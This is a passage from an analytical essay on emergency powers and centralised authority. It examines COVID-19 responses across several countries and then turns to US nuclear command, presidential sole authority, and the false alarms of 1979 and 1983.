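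Governments that abuse their powers are probably more likely to hide deaths, which should make abuse look more effective than it is. Abuse still showed no benefit in the reported deaths, which makes this result more convincing. But a government may crack down because its outbreak is bad, and this could conceal some benefit. A large hidden benefit is unlikely, since it is hard to see how disinformation or caging people would slow a virus. The finding is a reason to separate the strict parts of an emergency response from the abusive parts, and does not show that lockdowns failed.

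### Federations and regional power

Regime type is distinct from centralisation, since Britain and New Zealand are centralised democracies while Germany and the United States are federal ones. In *Policy performance in crisis*, Shafi and Mallinson (2025) compared 80 countries in 2020 and found that those whose regions had more authority, as measured by an index, tended to report more cases and deaths. The result held when they excluded autocracies.

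They had also expected policy in federations to change little for a while and then change sharply, because many bodies must agree. But policy changed in similar jumps in federal and unitary countries. They suggest that federations did worse at carrying out their policies because national and regional authorities issued conflicting messages, though they note that some federations, such as Germany and Australia, did relatively well.

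The size of the reported gap is not credible. The study gives average deaths of 69.2 per thousand people in countries with high regional authority and 4.5 in those with low authority, with 351 for the United States. That would mean COVID-19 killed more than a third of Americans in 2020. The figures match total deaths in thousands. The United States reported about 350,000 deaths that year, or roughly 1 per thousand people. India, listed at 149, had a reported death rate about a tenth of the American rate.

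This matters because federations tend to be large, and large countries have more deaths in total. The statistical models adjust for population density and age but not for population size. If the models use the same death figures as the averages, much of the apparent effect of regional authority may be due to larger populations. The study is therefore weak evidence that federalism increased deaths, even without considering differences in reporting.

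Other data also seem to weaken the case against regional power. In a sample of about 70 countries, the link between regional authority and reported deaths per million was clear up to September 2020, weak by the end of the year and gone by mid-2021. National and regional governments may have learned to work together, or the virus may have spread to places it had not reached at first.

Money may matter more than the division of authority. Across 445 regions in 26 OECD countries, excess mortality in 2020 and 2021 was higher where regions had unfunded mandates, meaning large responsibilities but little money to carry them out. A region might have to run hospitals, for example, without being able to afford enough nurses. After accounting for this mismatch, the analysis found no clear association between deaths and either political or fiscal decentralisation.

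The finding does not prove that unfunded mandates caused the deaths. The measure subtracts a region's spending per person from its political authority, after putting both on a common scale, so poor regions with elected governments will tend to score badly, and poverty harms health in many other ways. But the finding does suggest that giving regions the money for the duties they already have would be a less drastic remedy than taking powers away from them.

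### Spain's single command and Italy's regions

Italy and Spain are a closer comparison because both have tax-funded national health services run mainly by regions, and both suffered badly in the spring of 2020. Their governments organised the response differently.

Spain's government declared a "state of alarm" under the constitution on 14 March. Under a "single command", the health minister took over the regions' health powers and the government centralised the purchase of medical equipment. A council of regional health officials still met weekly, but mostly to receive information rather than make decisions. Angelici and colleagues describe shortages of masks and ventilators and trouble gathering data, which they attribute partly to the health ministry's lack of experience running a health service.

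Italy's constitution has no equivalent provision, though it lets the government issue temporary decrees in urgent cases. The government imposed a national lockdown, but the regions kept their powers over health and could add restrictions. For example, Campania closed its borders and Marche closed its schools.

The regions also handled the disease differently. Lombardy relied on hospitals, and two provinces turned whole hospitals into COVID-19 wards. Veneto tested widely, including people without symptoms, traced their contacts, and telephoned isolated patients every day. Veneto had fewer than 20,000 cases in the first wave and Lombardy about 80,000. Lombardy has twice as many people, so Veneto's case rate was about half as high. Veneto also tested more widely, so the real difference was probably greater.

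Italy did better than Spain on reported figures. By May, Italy had recorded about 33,000 deaths and Spain about 29,000, or roughly 550 and 620 per million people. Spain also had more hospital and intensive-care patients in the 75 days after the two countries had equal hospital numbers. Angelici and colleagues conclude that central command discouraged regions from experimenting and sharing what they learned.

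Raw excess mortality from January to April, however, was higher in Italy than in Spain. But Italy's deaths began to rise about ten days before Spain's, and the Spanish data stop on 22 April, so this comparison includes more of Italy's wave. Italy also has an older population. Angelici and colleagues cite Islam and colleagues (2021), who adjust for age and find lower excess mortality in Italy than in Spain over the whole of 2020. But 2020 includes the autumn, when the two countries had largely swapped systems, with Spain letting its regions manage the second state of alarm and Italy becoming more centralised.

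A more basic problem is that people who die of COVID-19 usually die about three weeks after infection. Most of the Spaniards who died before early April had therefore caught the virus before the single command existed, when the regions were still in charge. Central command could have affected those deaths only by changing the quality of hospital care. The comparison also covers just two countries, so it cannot separate the effect of the command structure from the effects of everything else that differed between Madrid and Milan.

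The contrast between Veneto and Lombardy is more informative. Regional freedom let Veneto find a better response, consistent with the argument for dispersal, but a neighbouring region may not copy such a response in time. Lombardy's health service was less integrated than Veneto's, so it could not simply adopt Veneto's methods in the middle of an outbreak. The central government could have ordered every region to trace contacts, but in February no one in Rome knew that Veneto's approach would work so well, and an order could not have created the staff to do the tracing.

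### American tests and American vaccines

The United States tried central control of two technologies in the same year, with opposite results. States bought much of their own protective equipment and ran most of their own testing, as Shafi and Mallinson describe, but the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided which tests they could use.

In normal times the FDA generally let qualified laboratories use tests they had designed themselves. After the emergency declaration of early February 2020, however, tests for the new virus needed an emergency authorisation. The FDA quickly authorised a test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, but many of the kits that the CDC sent to state laboratories gave unreliable results. University and hospital laboratories that could have made their own tests had to apply for authorisation first.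 On 29 February the FDA let them start testing while their applications were pending. South Korea had approved a private company's test on 4 February.

An emergency declaration thus slowed the response by adding an approval requirement. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, a single gatekeeper raised the chance of rejecting good proposals. The requirement had a reasonable purpose, since an inaccurate test can send infected people back to work. But when the one approved test failed, most of the country had no substitute, and the virus spread largely undetected for several weeks.

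On 15 May 2020, the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a joint programme of the health and defence departments that used central power to speed up vaccines. The government paid for large trials, and it ordered doses and helped build factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Vaccines had usually taken many years to develop, but the FDA authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later.

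The programme centralised funding and logistics but left competing companies to develop the vaccines. It supported six candidates, using three kinds of vaccine technology. If, for illustration, each had an independent 40 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 95 per cent. The country's early testing, by contrast, depended on a single test design.

Warp Speed was not the only reason vaccines arrived quickly. Pfizer took no federal development money, although it had an advance order for 100 million doses worth nearly $2 billion, and its partner BioNTech is German. Britain authorised their vaccine nine days before the United States did. Scientists had also worked on the underlying technology for decades. The programme was less successful at getting people vaccinated. It had aimed to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of December and reached about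 3 million, partly because states had received little money or preparation for giving the shots.

The programme also did not depend mainly on emergency powers. Congress had approved the money, and companies joined by contract. The government used special powers to give vaccine makers priority for scarce supplies, and the FDA used its emergency authority to allow the vaccines' use before full licensing, but the FDA still required trials with tens of thousands of volunteers. The two cases suggest that central power is most useful for funding many attempts and most harmful when it makes everyone wait for a single attempt.

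### Britain's lost week

Britain is the clearest case of a government that had the power to act quickly and didn't. In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, an official investigation led by a former judge, reported on political decision-making in the pandemic. It called the response of the UK's four governments "too little, too late" and described February 2020 as a lost month. England locked down on 23 March. The inquiry cited modelling that a lockdown a week earlier would have cut England's first-wave deaths by 48 per cent, or about 23,000. It also said that earlier and milder restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or even unnecessary.

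The estimate of 23,000 depends on the model used, but it is not extreme. Infections were then doubling every three or four days, so a week's delay at that pace would multiply them about fourfold. The inquiry's figure implies that the delay only about doubled the deaths. This is plausible because many people followed the government's advice on 16 March to avoid unnecessary contact, so an earlier order would have had less effect than the doubling time alone suggests.

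British ministers already had the authority to impose a lockdown. They issued the rules under a public health law from 1984 and had a large majority in Parliament. They waited because they underestimated how far the virus had spread, and because some advisers feared that people would tire of restrictions imposed too soon. More testing in February would probably have helped them more than wider powers.

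## What COVID-19 emergency measures left behind

No pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 has occurred since, so the evidence on preparedness for the next one is indirect. It covers whether people would still follow orders, whether experienced staff have stayed, and what officials may legally do.

### Australia's inquiry

Australia closed its international border in March 2020, and its states closed their borders to one another and imposed lockdowns, some very long. A senior public servant, an epidemiologist and an economist reported on their independent inquiry into the response in October 2024. They concluded that deaths would have been several times higher without leaders' early decisions (Crowley, 2024, *Review of Covid response finds Australians unlikely to accept lockdowns again*).

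According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *COVID-19 Response Inquiry Summary Report*, trust had eroded and Australians were unlikely to accept many of the measures again. The health minister, Mark Butler, said Australia was arguably worse placed to deal with a pandemic than in early 2020.

The reviewers also describe an earlier forecast of this kind that turned out to be wrong. Before 2020, Australian planners left lockdowns out of their pandemic plans because they thought people would not obey them, but most people obeyed. The new forecast is based on more experience, but it could also be wrong, especially if the next disease is deadlier.

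Trust rose when the restrictions began and fell only later, so strict measures alone cannot explain its loss. The reviewers list several causes. Some concern the measures themselves, such as how long they lasted and the vaccine mandates, which did the most damage according to the public consultation. Others concern how governments explained and ran them. Officials rarely published the advice behind their orders, state leaders contradicted one another while all claiming to follow the science, and some people could not get permission to visit dying relatives. A government could impose the same lockdown and still avoid most of these faults.

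Courts did little to make officials explain themselves. *Public health ethics* describes a legal challenge to Melbourne's night curfew, which failed because the official who signed the order considered it justified. The court did not have to decide whether evidence supported the curfew.

Better explanation might not solve the whole problem, however. The reviewers note that restrictions may cause more distrust the more effective they are and the longer they last. People who see few infections around them have less reason to believe they still need the rules.

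The inquiry has better evidence of how people felt than of why they felt that way. It relied partly on focus groups and public submissions, and people with a grievance are more likely to write in. People may also not know why their trust changed. The reviewers do cite a fall in voluntary vaccination to dangerously low levels, which they link to the mandates. Behaviour is better evidence than opinion, but uptake of childhood vaccines has also fallen in England, which never had a general COVID-19 mandate.

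The response also exhausted the people who ran it. Many of these health workers, officials and political leaders have left their posts, which the reviewers call a risk to the country's resilience. Emergency measures added to the workload. For example, officials had 72 hours to set up hotel quarantine. But a weaker response would have filled the hospitals and exhausted nurses as well, so the departures provide little evidence about whether emergency powers were a mistake.

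### Trust before and after lockdowns

Panel surveys, which question the same people several times, are better than an inquiry at showing when trust changed. In New Zealand, trust in politicians jumped as soon as the government announced its strictest lockdown in March 2020. *Political attitude change over time following COVID-19 lockdown* found that trust was still high five months later among supporters of both the governing party and the main opposition party. By then, New Zealand had nearly eliminated the virus and lifted most restrictions. A severe emergency measure can therefore raise trust, at least when it works quickly and ends.

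In many other places the early gain faded. *The COVID-19 pandemic eroded system support but not social solidarity* followed people in four Western democracies. As people came to feel more burdened by the pandemic, they became less satisfied with their political system, although their support for democracy itself and their solidarity with other citizens held up. Comparing each person with their own earlier answers removes the effect of fixed traits, such as a suspicious temperament, but not the effect of other changes. For example, someone who loses a job because of the pandemic may feel more burdened and blame the government, whether or not there is a lockdown.

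Aassve, Capezzone and colleagues (2024), in *Social and political trust diverge during a crisis*, surveyed almost 1,000 people in the United States up to three times in 2020. Trust in the federal government fell, mainly among Republicans, even though the president was a Republican. In an experiment during the last round, the researchers gave some participants, chosen at random, good or bad news about the country's health and economic record. Bad news lowered trust in the federal government among people who had voted for President Trump. This is the best causal evidence in any of these studies, and the cause was a belief that the government had performed badly rather than anger at strict orders.

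The English figures also fit the explanation that trust depends on how well the government performs. *Public trust in the Government to control the spread of COVID-19* found that only 28 per cent of people had a fair amount or a great deal of trust in the government to do this around New Year 2021, when cases were highest and the third national lockdown was about to begin. By the second half of March, after a period spent mostly in lockdown, cases were low, restrictions were starting to ease, and the figure had risen to 44 per cent.

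The length of restrictions seems to matter more to the public than their severity. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* cites a German experiment in which people objected mainly to longer lockdowns and cared much less how extensive the rules were. *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support* summarises surveys in eight countries, which found that weariness grew with both time and strictness, and also when the disease became less severe. The Australian reviewers expect people to tolerate only short, sharp lockdowns, if any. If they are right, a government that imposes strict rules early might lose less trust than one that imposes milder rules for a year, provided that acting early lets it lift the rules sooner.

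Most of this evidence ends in 2020 or 2021, which is too soon to show lasting damage. *Post-Pandemic Surges in Public Trust in the United Kingdom* reports that public trust later recovered there.

Comparing Albury and Wodonga, in Australia, could test whether emergency measures caused a lasting loss of trust. The two are practically one town, but a state border runs between them, and Wodonga's state, Victoria, imposed longer lockdowns than Albury's, New South Wales. If, years later, people in Wodonga were still less willing than people in Albury to be vaccinated or to isolate, the longer lockdowns would be a likely cause. If trust had fallen equally on both sides, the pandemic itself or national politics would be a better explanation.

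### American states take powers away

In the United States, state governors and health officials hold most public health powers. From 2021, many state legislatures reacted to the emergency measures by cutting those powers back. Some governors now have less authority than they had before the crisis, which is the opposite of a ratchet.

Counts of these laws differ widely. Davis, Dedon and colleagues, in *Emergency powers and the pandemic*, found at least 70 restrictive laws from the 2020 and 2021 sessions. The Center for Public Health Law Research's *Trends in US State Public Health Emergency Laws, 2021–2022* (2023) counts 191 laws on public health authority between January 2021 and May 2022, all but 17 of them restrictive. Many dealt only with COVID-19. For the next pandemic, the most useful count is by the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello and her co-authors, who looked for restrictions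 that reach beyond COVID-19 and found 65 laws in 24 states up to April 2023. Stanford Health Policy's *States Adopt Dangerous Legal Reforms Undercutting Public Health Emergency Powers* (2024) gives examples of what they restrict:

| New restriction | States |
|---|---|
| Officials may not require vaccination or proof of it | 4 |
| Officials may not require masks | 5 |
| Officials have less power to close businesses | 7 |
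| Officials have less power to restrict religious gatherings | 11 |

Mello and her co-authors think these laws have made the country less able to respond. The Network for Public Health Law's *State Laws Limiting Public Health Protections* takes the same view and describes a Tennessee law that lets public bodies require masks only under "severe conditions", meaning that the governor has declared an emergency over COVID-19 and at least 1 in 100 residents have caught it within 14 days. By then, a mask rule would be too late to prevent most of the spread. The condition also names COVID-19, so it might never apply to a different disease.

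Others see these changes as overdue limits. Michigan's governor relied on a 1945 law that let her extend an emergency indefinitely, until the state's supreme court struck it down. In May 2021, Pennsylvania's voters amended their constitution so that an emergency declaration ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes such limits but regrets that they came only after governors had used the powers, which made the limits reactive and needlessly partisan.

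The two sides are partly talking about different laws. A governor who may act alone for 21 days can still respond at once, the legislature has three weeks to meet, and the governor must then give reasons for continuing. The main danger of such a limit is that a divided legislature lets a necessary order lapse. A ban on mask or vaccine requirements is worse for preparedness, because it rules out a measure before anyone knows whether the next disease will make it necessary. Mello and her co-authors make a similar distinction. They accept that some procedural checks could help, such as a duty to explain health orders, and object most to the bans.

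The old laws also had faults. The O'Neill Institute (2023), a health law centre at Georgetown University, considers American emergency powers both too limited and too broad. States had designed these powers with bioterrorism in mind, so the laws did not clearly allow some measures that a long epidemic needs, and they held officials less accountable than the public expected. The Commonwealth Fund's *Modernizing public health emergency powers laws again* calls the new restrictions dangerous overreach but agrees that the earlier balance did not suit a prolonged pandemic.

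Strict measures alone probably did not cause the backlash, since Florida reacted more strongly than California, which kept its restrictions much longer. Florida lifted most of its restrictions in September 2020 and limited local health orders to seven days, while California passed nothing comparable. Party politics probably explains more of the pattern. Some of the new laws also centralise power by forbidding cities and counties to adopt stricter rules than the state, so a city that spots an outbreak early would have to wait for the governor to act.

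Some changes increased capacity rather than reducing it. Davis and colleagues found that at least 19 states passed laws in 2021 that let more kinds of people give vaccines or otherwise enlarged the vaccination workforce. Arkansas, for example, let pharmacists vaccinate children aged three and older. Many governors had first tried such changes under emergency orders, so in these cases temporary powers led to useful legislation.

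In June 2026, amid worries about hantavirus and Ebola, NPR's *Weakened public health powers raise outbreak risks* reported that more than half of the states had changed their public health powers. At least 15 laws in 11 states restrict the declaration of a health emergency. Lawrence Gostin, a public health lawyer at Georgetown, said the country was in a much weaker position than before, citing the new laws and the loss of political backing and experienced health commissioners. James Hodge of Arizona State University was content to see more accountability for the most restrictive measures. No large epidemic has tested either opinion, but officials may lose time working out which powers they still have.

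### China's exit

China kept COVID-19 rare for almost three years with lockdowns, mass testing and compulsory quarantine. *Sex- and age-specific differences in excess mortality in China* (Li, 2025) cites an estimate of about 17,900 excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, in a country of 1.4 billion people. On 7 December 2022, after the more contagious Omicron variant had spread despite the controls, the government abandoned them. About nine in ten people caught the virus within about six weeks.

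The authorities reported about 81,000 deaths in hospital, but they have not published full death records for the wave. *Excess mortality in Mainland China* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed attempts to estimate the real death toll and found four national figures. The lowest is from *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Huang, Li and Yin, 2023), and the highest is from *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023). Raphson and Lipsitch produced one of the other two, and a team led by Jha produced the other.

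| Estimate | Main data | Months covered | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Li and Yin | Web searches about funerals and mourning | 3 | 0.71 million |
| Raphson and Lipsitch (cities only) | Obituaries of academics | 2 | 0.92 million |
| Jha's team | Survey about deaths in the family | 2 | 1.35 million |
| Xiao and colleagues (ages 30 and over) | University obituaries and web searches | 2 | 1.87 million |

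The estimates differ less than they seem to. Huang, Li and Yin put total deaths at 2.9 million, between the totals from Jha's team and from Xiao and colleagues. Their estimate of excess deaths is lower mainly because they cover an extra month and therefore subtract another month of ordinary deaths.

All four estimates are shaky, and Fung and colleagues rate each at high risk of bias. Xiao and colleagues extrapolated to the whole country from 203 deaths at three universities, and their estimate ranges from 0.71 to 4.43 million excess deaths. But official records from one district of Shanghai give their figure some support. Deaths there were 174 per cent above normal during the wave, close to the 176 per cent rise that Xiao and colleagues had estimated for Shanghai as a whole. One district cannot confirm a national total, but an excess of more than a million deaths looks likely.

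China's strong early controls probably saved many lives. COVID-19 killed about 1.16 million Americans, or roughly 3.5 in every 1,000. Xiao and colleagues estimate 1.3 deaths per 1,000 people in China, and even the top of their range is about 3.1. If the virus had swept through China in 2020, no one would have been vaccinated. The controls delayed a nationwide wave by almost three years, but it is harder to explain why the country was not better prepared when they ended.

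The clearest failure was in vaccinating the oldest people. By the summer of 2022, only 72 per cent of people aged 80 and over in a national survey had completed the first course and 47 per cent had received a booster (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022, *COVID-19 non-vaccination among older adults in China*). The true rates may have been lower, since *Achilles’ heel* (Deng and Grépin, 2024) cites 51 per cent for a first dose in this age group, compared with 81 per cent in the survey. In the wave that followed, four-fifths of the people who died at Peking University were 85 or older.

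Successful containment may have contributed to this. China vaccinated working-age adults first and began offering vaccines to people over 60 only in April 2021, partly because its trials had included few of them. Officials reasoned that vaccinated younger adults would protect their parents. Clinics turned away older people with common conditions such as high blood pressure or diabetes. With almost no virus circulating, a doctor could reasonably worry more about side effects than about infection. This resembles risk compensation, except that authorities and doctors relaxed at least as much as the public did. Of the unvaccinated people in the survey, 48 per cent said they had a condition that ruled the vaccine out, while only 9 per cent said they doubted its safety or effectiveness.

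Deng and Grépin also blame complacency and the government's preoccupation with outbreaks. Only 25 of the 95 official press conferences they studied focused on vaccination. Their evidence comes from public statements because they could not interview the decision-makers. Australia and New Zealand also kept the virus out for long periods, but they vaccinated nearly all their older people before reopening, so strict control does not have to end as it did in China. However, while the controls hold, they make delays in vaccination look harmless.

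Central control also made reopening more dangerous. The government lifted the rules everywhere with one decision, and in most provinces searches about funerals peaked on the same day, 25 December. Provinces could hardly send each other medical help when all their hospitals were full. A phased reopening would have spread out the demand on hospitals. In May 2022, researchers had projected about 1.55 million deaths from an uncontrolled Omicron wave and recommended a scheduled phased reopening. The government published its plan to speed up vaccination of the elderly on 29 November, eight days before it dropped the controls.

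### New agencies and an unfinished treaty

Governments also built new institutions. In 2021, the European Union set up an authority to develop, buy and stockpile medical supplies for health emergencies. Australia's Centre for Disease Control, which the inquiry hoped would help restore trust, became an independent agency in January 2026. The shock of the pandemic contributed more to these gains than emergency powers did, since Britain also created a health security agency despite locking down late. The United States has instead cut the budget and staff of its own CDC.

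Amendments to the International Health Regulations took effect in September 2025. They add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", to the system for reporting outbreaks. The United States rejected them.

Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding, but it does not yet bind anyone. Countries cannot sign or ratify it until they agree on an annex about sharing pathogens, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*. The agreement centralises very little authority because it gives WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccine mandates.

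Talks on the annex failed again in May 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *WHO’s pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing*, richer countries want laboratories to share samples and genetic data quickly, but they resist making companies sign enforceable contracts in return. Developing countries fear handing over the data without any guarantee of receiving the vaccines. Negotiators now aim to have the annex ready for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

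## Command of nuclear weapons

A missile launched from Russia would reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half as long. The United States therefore lets the president alone order the use of nuclear weapons, a rule known as sole authority. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president may ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order.

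Sole authority is permanent, unlike the emergency powers in earlier sections. A president can use it without declaring an emergency, and can order a nuclear strike before anyone has attacked. But its procedures are meant for the most extreme emergency, a surprise attack that could destroy the government before it can respond.

### From warning to launch

Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, sets out how the United States would respond to a Russian missile attack:

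| Minutes after the Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the heat of the missiles' engines and alert the command centres |
| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that the attack is real |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call the advisers they can reach |
| 9 to 10 | The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, briefs the president on the options |
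| 10 to 17 | The president decides, while ground radars check the satellites' warning |
| 17 to 17.5 | The president gives the order and proves his or her identity with a code |
| 18 to 20 | The Pentagon sends the launch order and the codes that unlock the missiles |
| 20 to 22 | Launch crews check that the order is genuine and unlock the missiles |
| 22 to 27 | Land-based missiles fire |
| 27 to 30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

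American submarines would begin firing at about minute 35. Nobody can recall a missile after launch.

On this timeline, the president has about seven minutes to decide. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates of less than 10 minutes, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative estimates two or three minutes at best. An attack from nearby submarines might leave no time to decide, because the steps before and after the decision alone take about 15 minutes.

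Officials do most of the deliberating about nuclear strikes years in advance. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes how military planners choose targets and lawyers check the plans against the laws of war. The president can then pick from a short list of options, which a former military aide compared to a breakfast menu. Planners could add a small strike during a crisis, but they would not have time to prepare a large new one.

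The president might also have to decide alone. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* describes exercises and real missile alerts in which key advisers often failed to join the call in time.

Launch crews are also a weak check. Each squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five crews of two officers, and only two crews have to turn their keys for the missiles to fire. This lets the squadron respond even if an attack has destroyed three of its launch centres. If each crew independently had an even chance of refusing the order, the missiles would still fire about 81 per cent of the time. Crews in underground bunkers would also know too little to judge whether the order was lawful.

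The main purpose of prompt launch is to convince Russia beforehand that an attack could not prevent retaliation. It would allow the United States to use land-based missiles that might otherwise be destroyed, but it would not stop the Russian warheads already in flight. Submarines at sea can also deter an attack, and they do not need to launch quickly. Winnefeld (2019), a retired American admiral, argues that an option to delay the response would make everyone safer. Defenders of prompt launch reply that presidents can already choose to wait, and that having both options strengthens deterrence.

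### Always and never

In the earlier worked example, a wrong response made the loss five times larger. A launch on a false warning would be much worse, because it would start a nuclear war when there had been no attack.

Nuclear weapons must always work when a legitimate authority orders their use and must never go off otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called the difficulty of meeting both requirements the always/never problem. The Institute for Security and Technology (2020) describes command systems as a balance between positive control, which serves the first requirement, and negative control, which serves the second. Many measures that help meet one requirement undermine the other. Requiring a second key, for example, makes an unauthorised launch harder but adds another way for an authorised launch to fail.

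Sole authority began as a form of negative control. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, the army's chief of staff forbade releasing another atomic bomb over Japan without the president's express authority. President Truman told his cabinet that he could not bear to kill another 100,000 people. In 1948 he refused to give the military custody of the bombs, saying he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one.

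Knight-Boyle explains that speed later became the main argument for sole authority. The rule outlasted its original purpose in a way that resembles Higgs's ratchet. It still guards against a reckless officer, but not against a mistaken president. It also creates a new risk that an enemy might prevent any response by killing the president.

Advance delegation reduces that risk by letting commanders act when they cannot reach the president. President Eisenhower first granted such authority in 1956, for defence against bombers, and by 1959 he had extended it to other major attacks. In 1961 President Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy warned that a commander facing a substantial Russian military action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Standing orders also called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack.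 President Johnson revised these orders in 1968, on the unanimous advice of the officials he consulted. The last known delegated authority, which covered air defence, ended in 1992. By then, better warning and communications had made delegation less necessary.

Coded locks prevent an officer who holds a nuclear weapon from using it without a code from above, which protects against theft and disobedience. But if an attack destroys every centre that can send the code, a loyal crew cannot use the weapon either. Submarines can easily lose contact with their commanders, and the United States only finished removing its submarine crews' ability to launch without contact in 1997.

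### Two false alarms

On 9 November 1979, American command centres received a false warning of a massive Soviet attack. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* attributes it to a training tape that someone had put into the warning computer by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) disputes this common explanation. It reports that software for testing the computers of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, had somehow sent a simulated attack to the live displays. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

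In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded an account that Defense Secretary Harold Brown prepared for President Carter. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed inconsistencies within 60 seconds. NORAD's screens showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but radars in normal working order detected none, and the warning satellites reported no launches. A conference of officers judged the attack false in less than six minutes, although the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's own assessment at eight minutes. By then, ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane had taken off, though the president was not aboard.

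In a well-known story, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a 3 a.m. call reporting an attack and prepared to wake Carter. The National Security Archive places the call during the November alarm, but Kimball (2019) dates it to another false alarm on 3 June 1980. The later date is more plausible because the November alarm came in the daytime.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system falsely reported five American missiles, one after another, and rated the warning's reliability as "highest". Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, doubted it because he expected the United States to start a war with a massive strike. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he also recalled that the alert had seemed suspiciously clear and that a separate group of operators had seen no missiles. He reported a malfunction, though he later put the odds that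 he was right at only 50-50. After 23 minutes without an explosion, he knew the alarm was false.

Forden, Podvig and Postol think that high clouds over a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors (*False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000). Petrov was fortunate that the clouds caused only five false launch warnings, because hundreds would have looked much more like the attack he had been told to expect.

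Many popular accounts say that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Pavel Podvig, writing for the research project Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), considers this unlikely. At least three levels of command above Petrov would have assessed the warning, and the Soviet Union planned to retaliate only after nuclear explosions on its own soil. Podvig thinks the General Staff would at most have issued a preliminary command to ready its forces. His explanation is more convincing than the BBC's statement that Soviet protocol called for retaliation, because he considers how the whole command system worked. But readying the forces could also have been dangerous if American commanders had noticed and taken it for preparation to attack.

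### What stopped the alarms

Central control helped in both cases because it prevented junior officers from launching missiles. But neither country's leader had to recognise the mistake, because other people did. They used information that the faulty system had not produced, though Petrov also relied partly on his own sense of what an attack should look like.

The independence of these checks mattered more than their number. In 1979 several command centres displayed the same apparent attack, but their agreement did not confirm it because the same computer system fed all of them. The satellites and radars were real checks because they detected missiles separately. If two independent sensors each give a false alarm on one day in 100, both will do so on the same day only about once in 10,000 days. If a single fault can mislead both, they might give a false alarm together once in 100 days.

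This arrangement partly eases Perrow's dilemma that some systems need central and local control at once. Only those at the top can order a launch, but people at lower levels can challenge a warning that might lead to one.

The political scientist Scott Sagan was less reassured by such safeguards. His book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) tests Perrow's theory and the more optimistic theory of high reliability organisations. Its cases include the Cuban missile crisis, NORAD's warning system and a bomber crash near Thule, Greenland, according to a review by Robertson. According to an abstract of Sagan's research, *Limits of safety*, backups in complex systems often create hidden ways for several parts to fail together.

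The bomber that crashed near Thule in 1968 carried four hydrogen bombs and was there partly to confirm that the early-warning radar at Thule was still intact. If it had hit the radar and a bomb had exploded, commanders would have lost contact with both, just as they might in a Soviet attack. The bomber was meant as a backup to the radar, but losing both would have made a false alarm more convincing.

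Sagan also argues that organisations learn too little from near-accidents because their members have interests to protect. Brown's account of the 1979 alarm may be an example. He told Carter that the events were reassuring overall and that nobody had ordered extra alert measures for the nuclear forces, but the Harvard Crimson's *How Likely Is Accidental Nuclear War* reports that the crews of about 1,000 missile silos went on alert. The Defense Department built a separate training facility to prevent a repeat, but seven months later a faulty computer chip caused another false alarm, in which screens showed two missiles, then none, then 200.

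The record also supports a more favourable view. The Harvard Crimson reports 3,703 routine conferences about missile warnings between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 148 about displays that seemed to indicate a possible attack. Only five led to a formal threat assessment, and none reached the highest level, which would have included the president. But most of these checks took place in peacetime, and Sagan argues that officers might have reacted more dangerously if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or serious political tension.

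Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces a passage giving Sagan's overall verdict that the military did worse than people knew but better than they should have expected. Sagan attributes the problems to the limits of organisations rather than to incompetence.

No country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, which could reflect good design or luck. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for 81 years would be about 44 per cent, compared with about 92 per cent if the annual chance were 0.1 per cent. The record is about twice as likely under the lower risk, so it is only weak evidence that the lower figure is right rather than the higher one. It is strong evidence against a constant risk of 10 per cent a year, under which the chance of avoiding nuclear war for so long would be about 1 in 5,000.

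### Wartime secrecy and the arms race

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows how much a government can achieve by concentrating authority. It spent about $2 billion from 1942 to 1945 and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. Its managers pursued several ways of producing bomb material and two bomb designs at once, much as Operation Warp Speed later backed several vaccines at once.

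The Manhattan Project's secrecy left few people able to question its purpose. Truman did not learn of the project until he became president in April 1945. A memorandum he read that month assumed that the United States would use the bomb and stated that the target had always been Japan. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, later described Truman's role as "one of noninterference". Many of the scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb, but the work continued after Germany surrendered.

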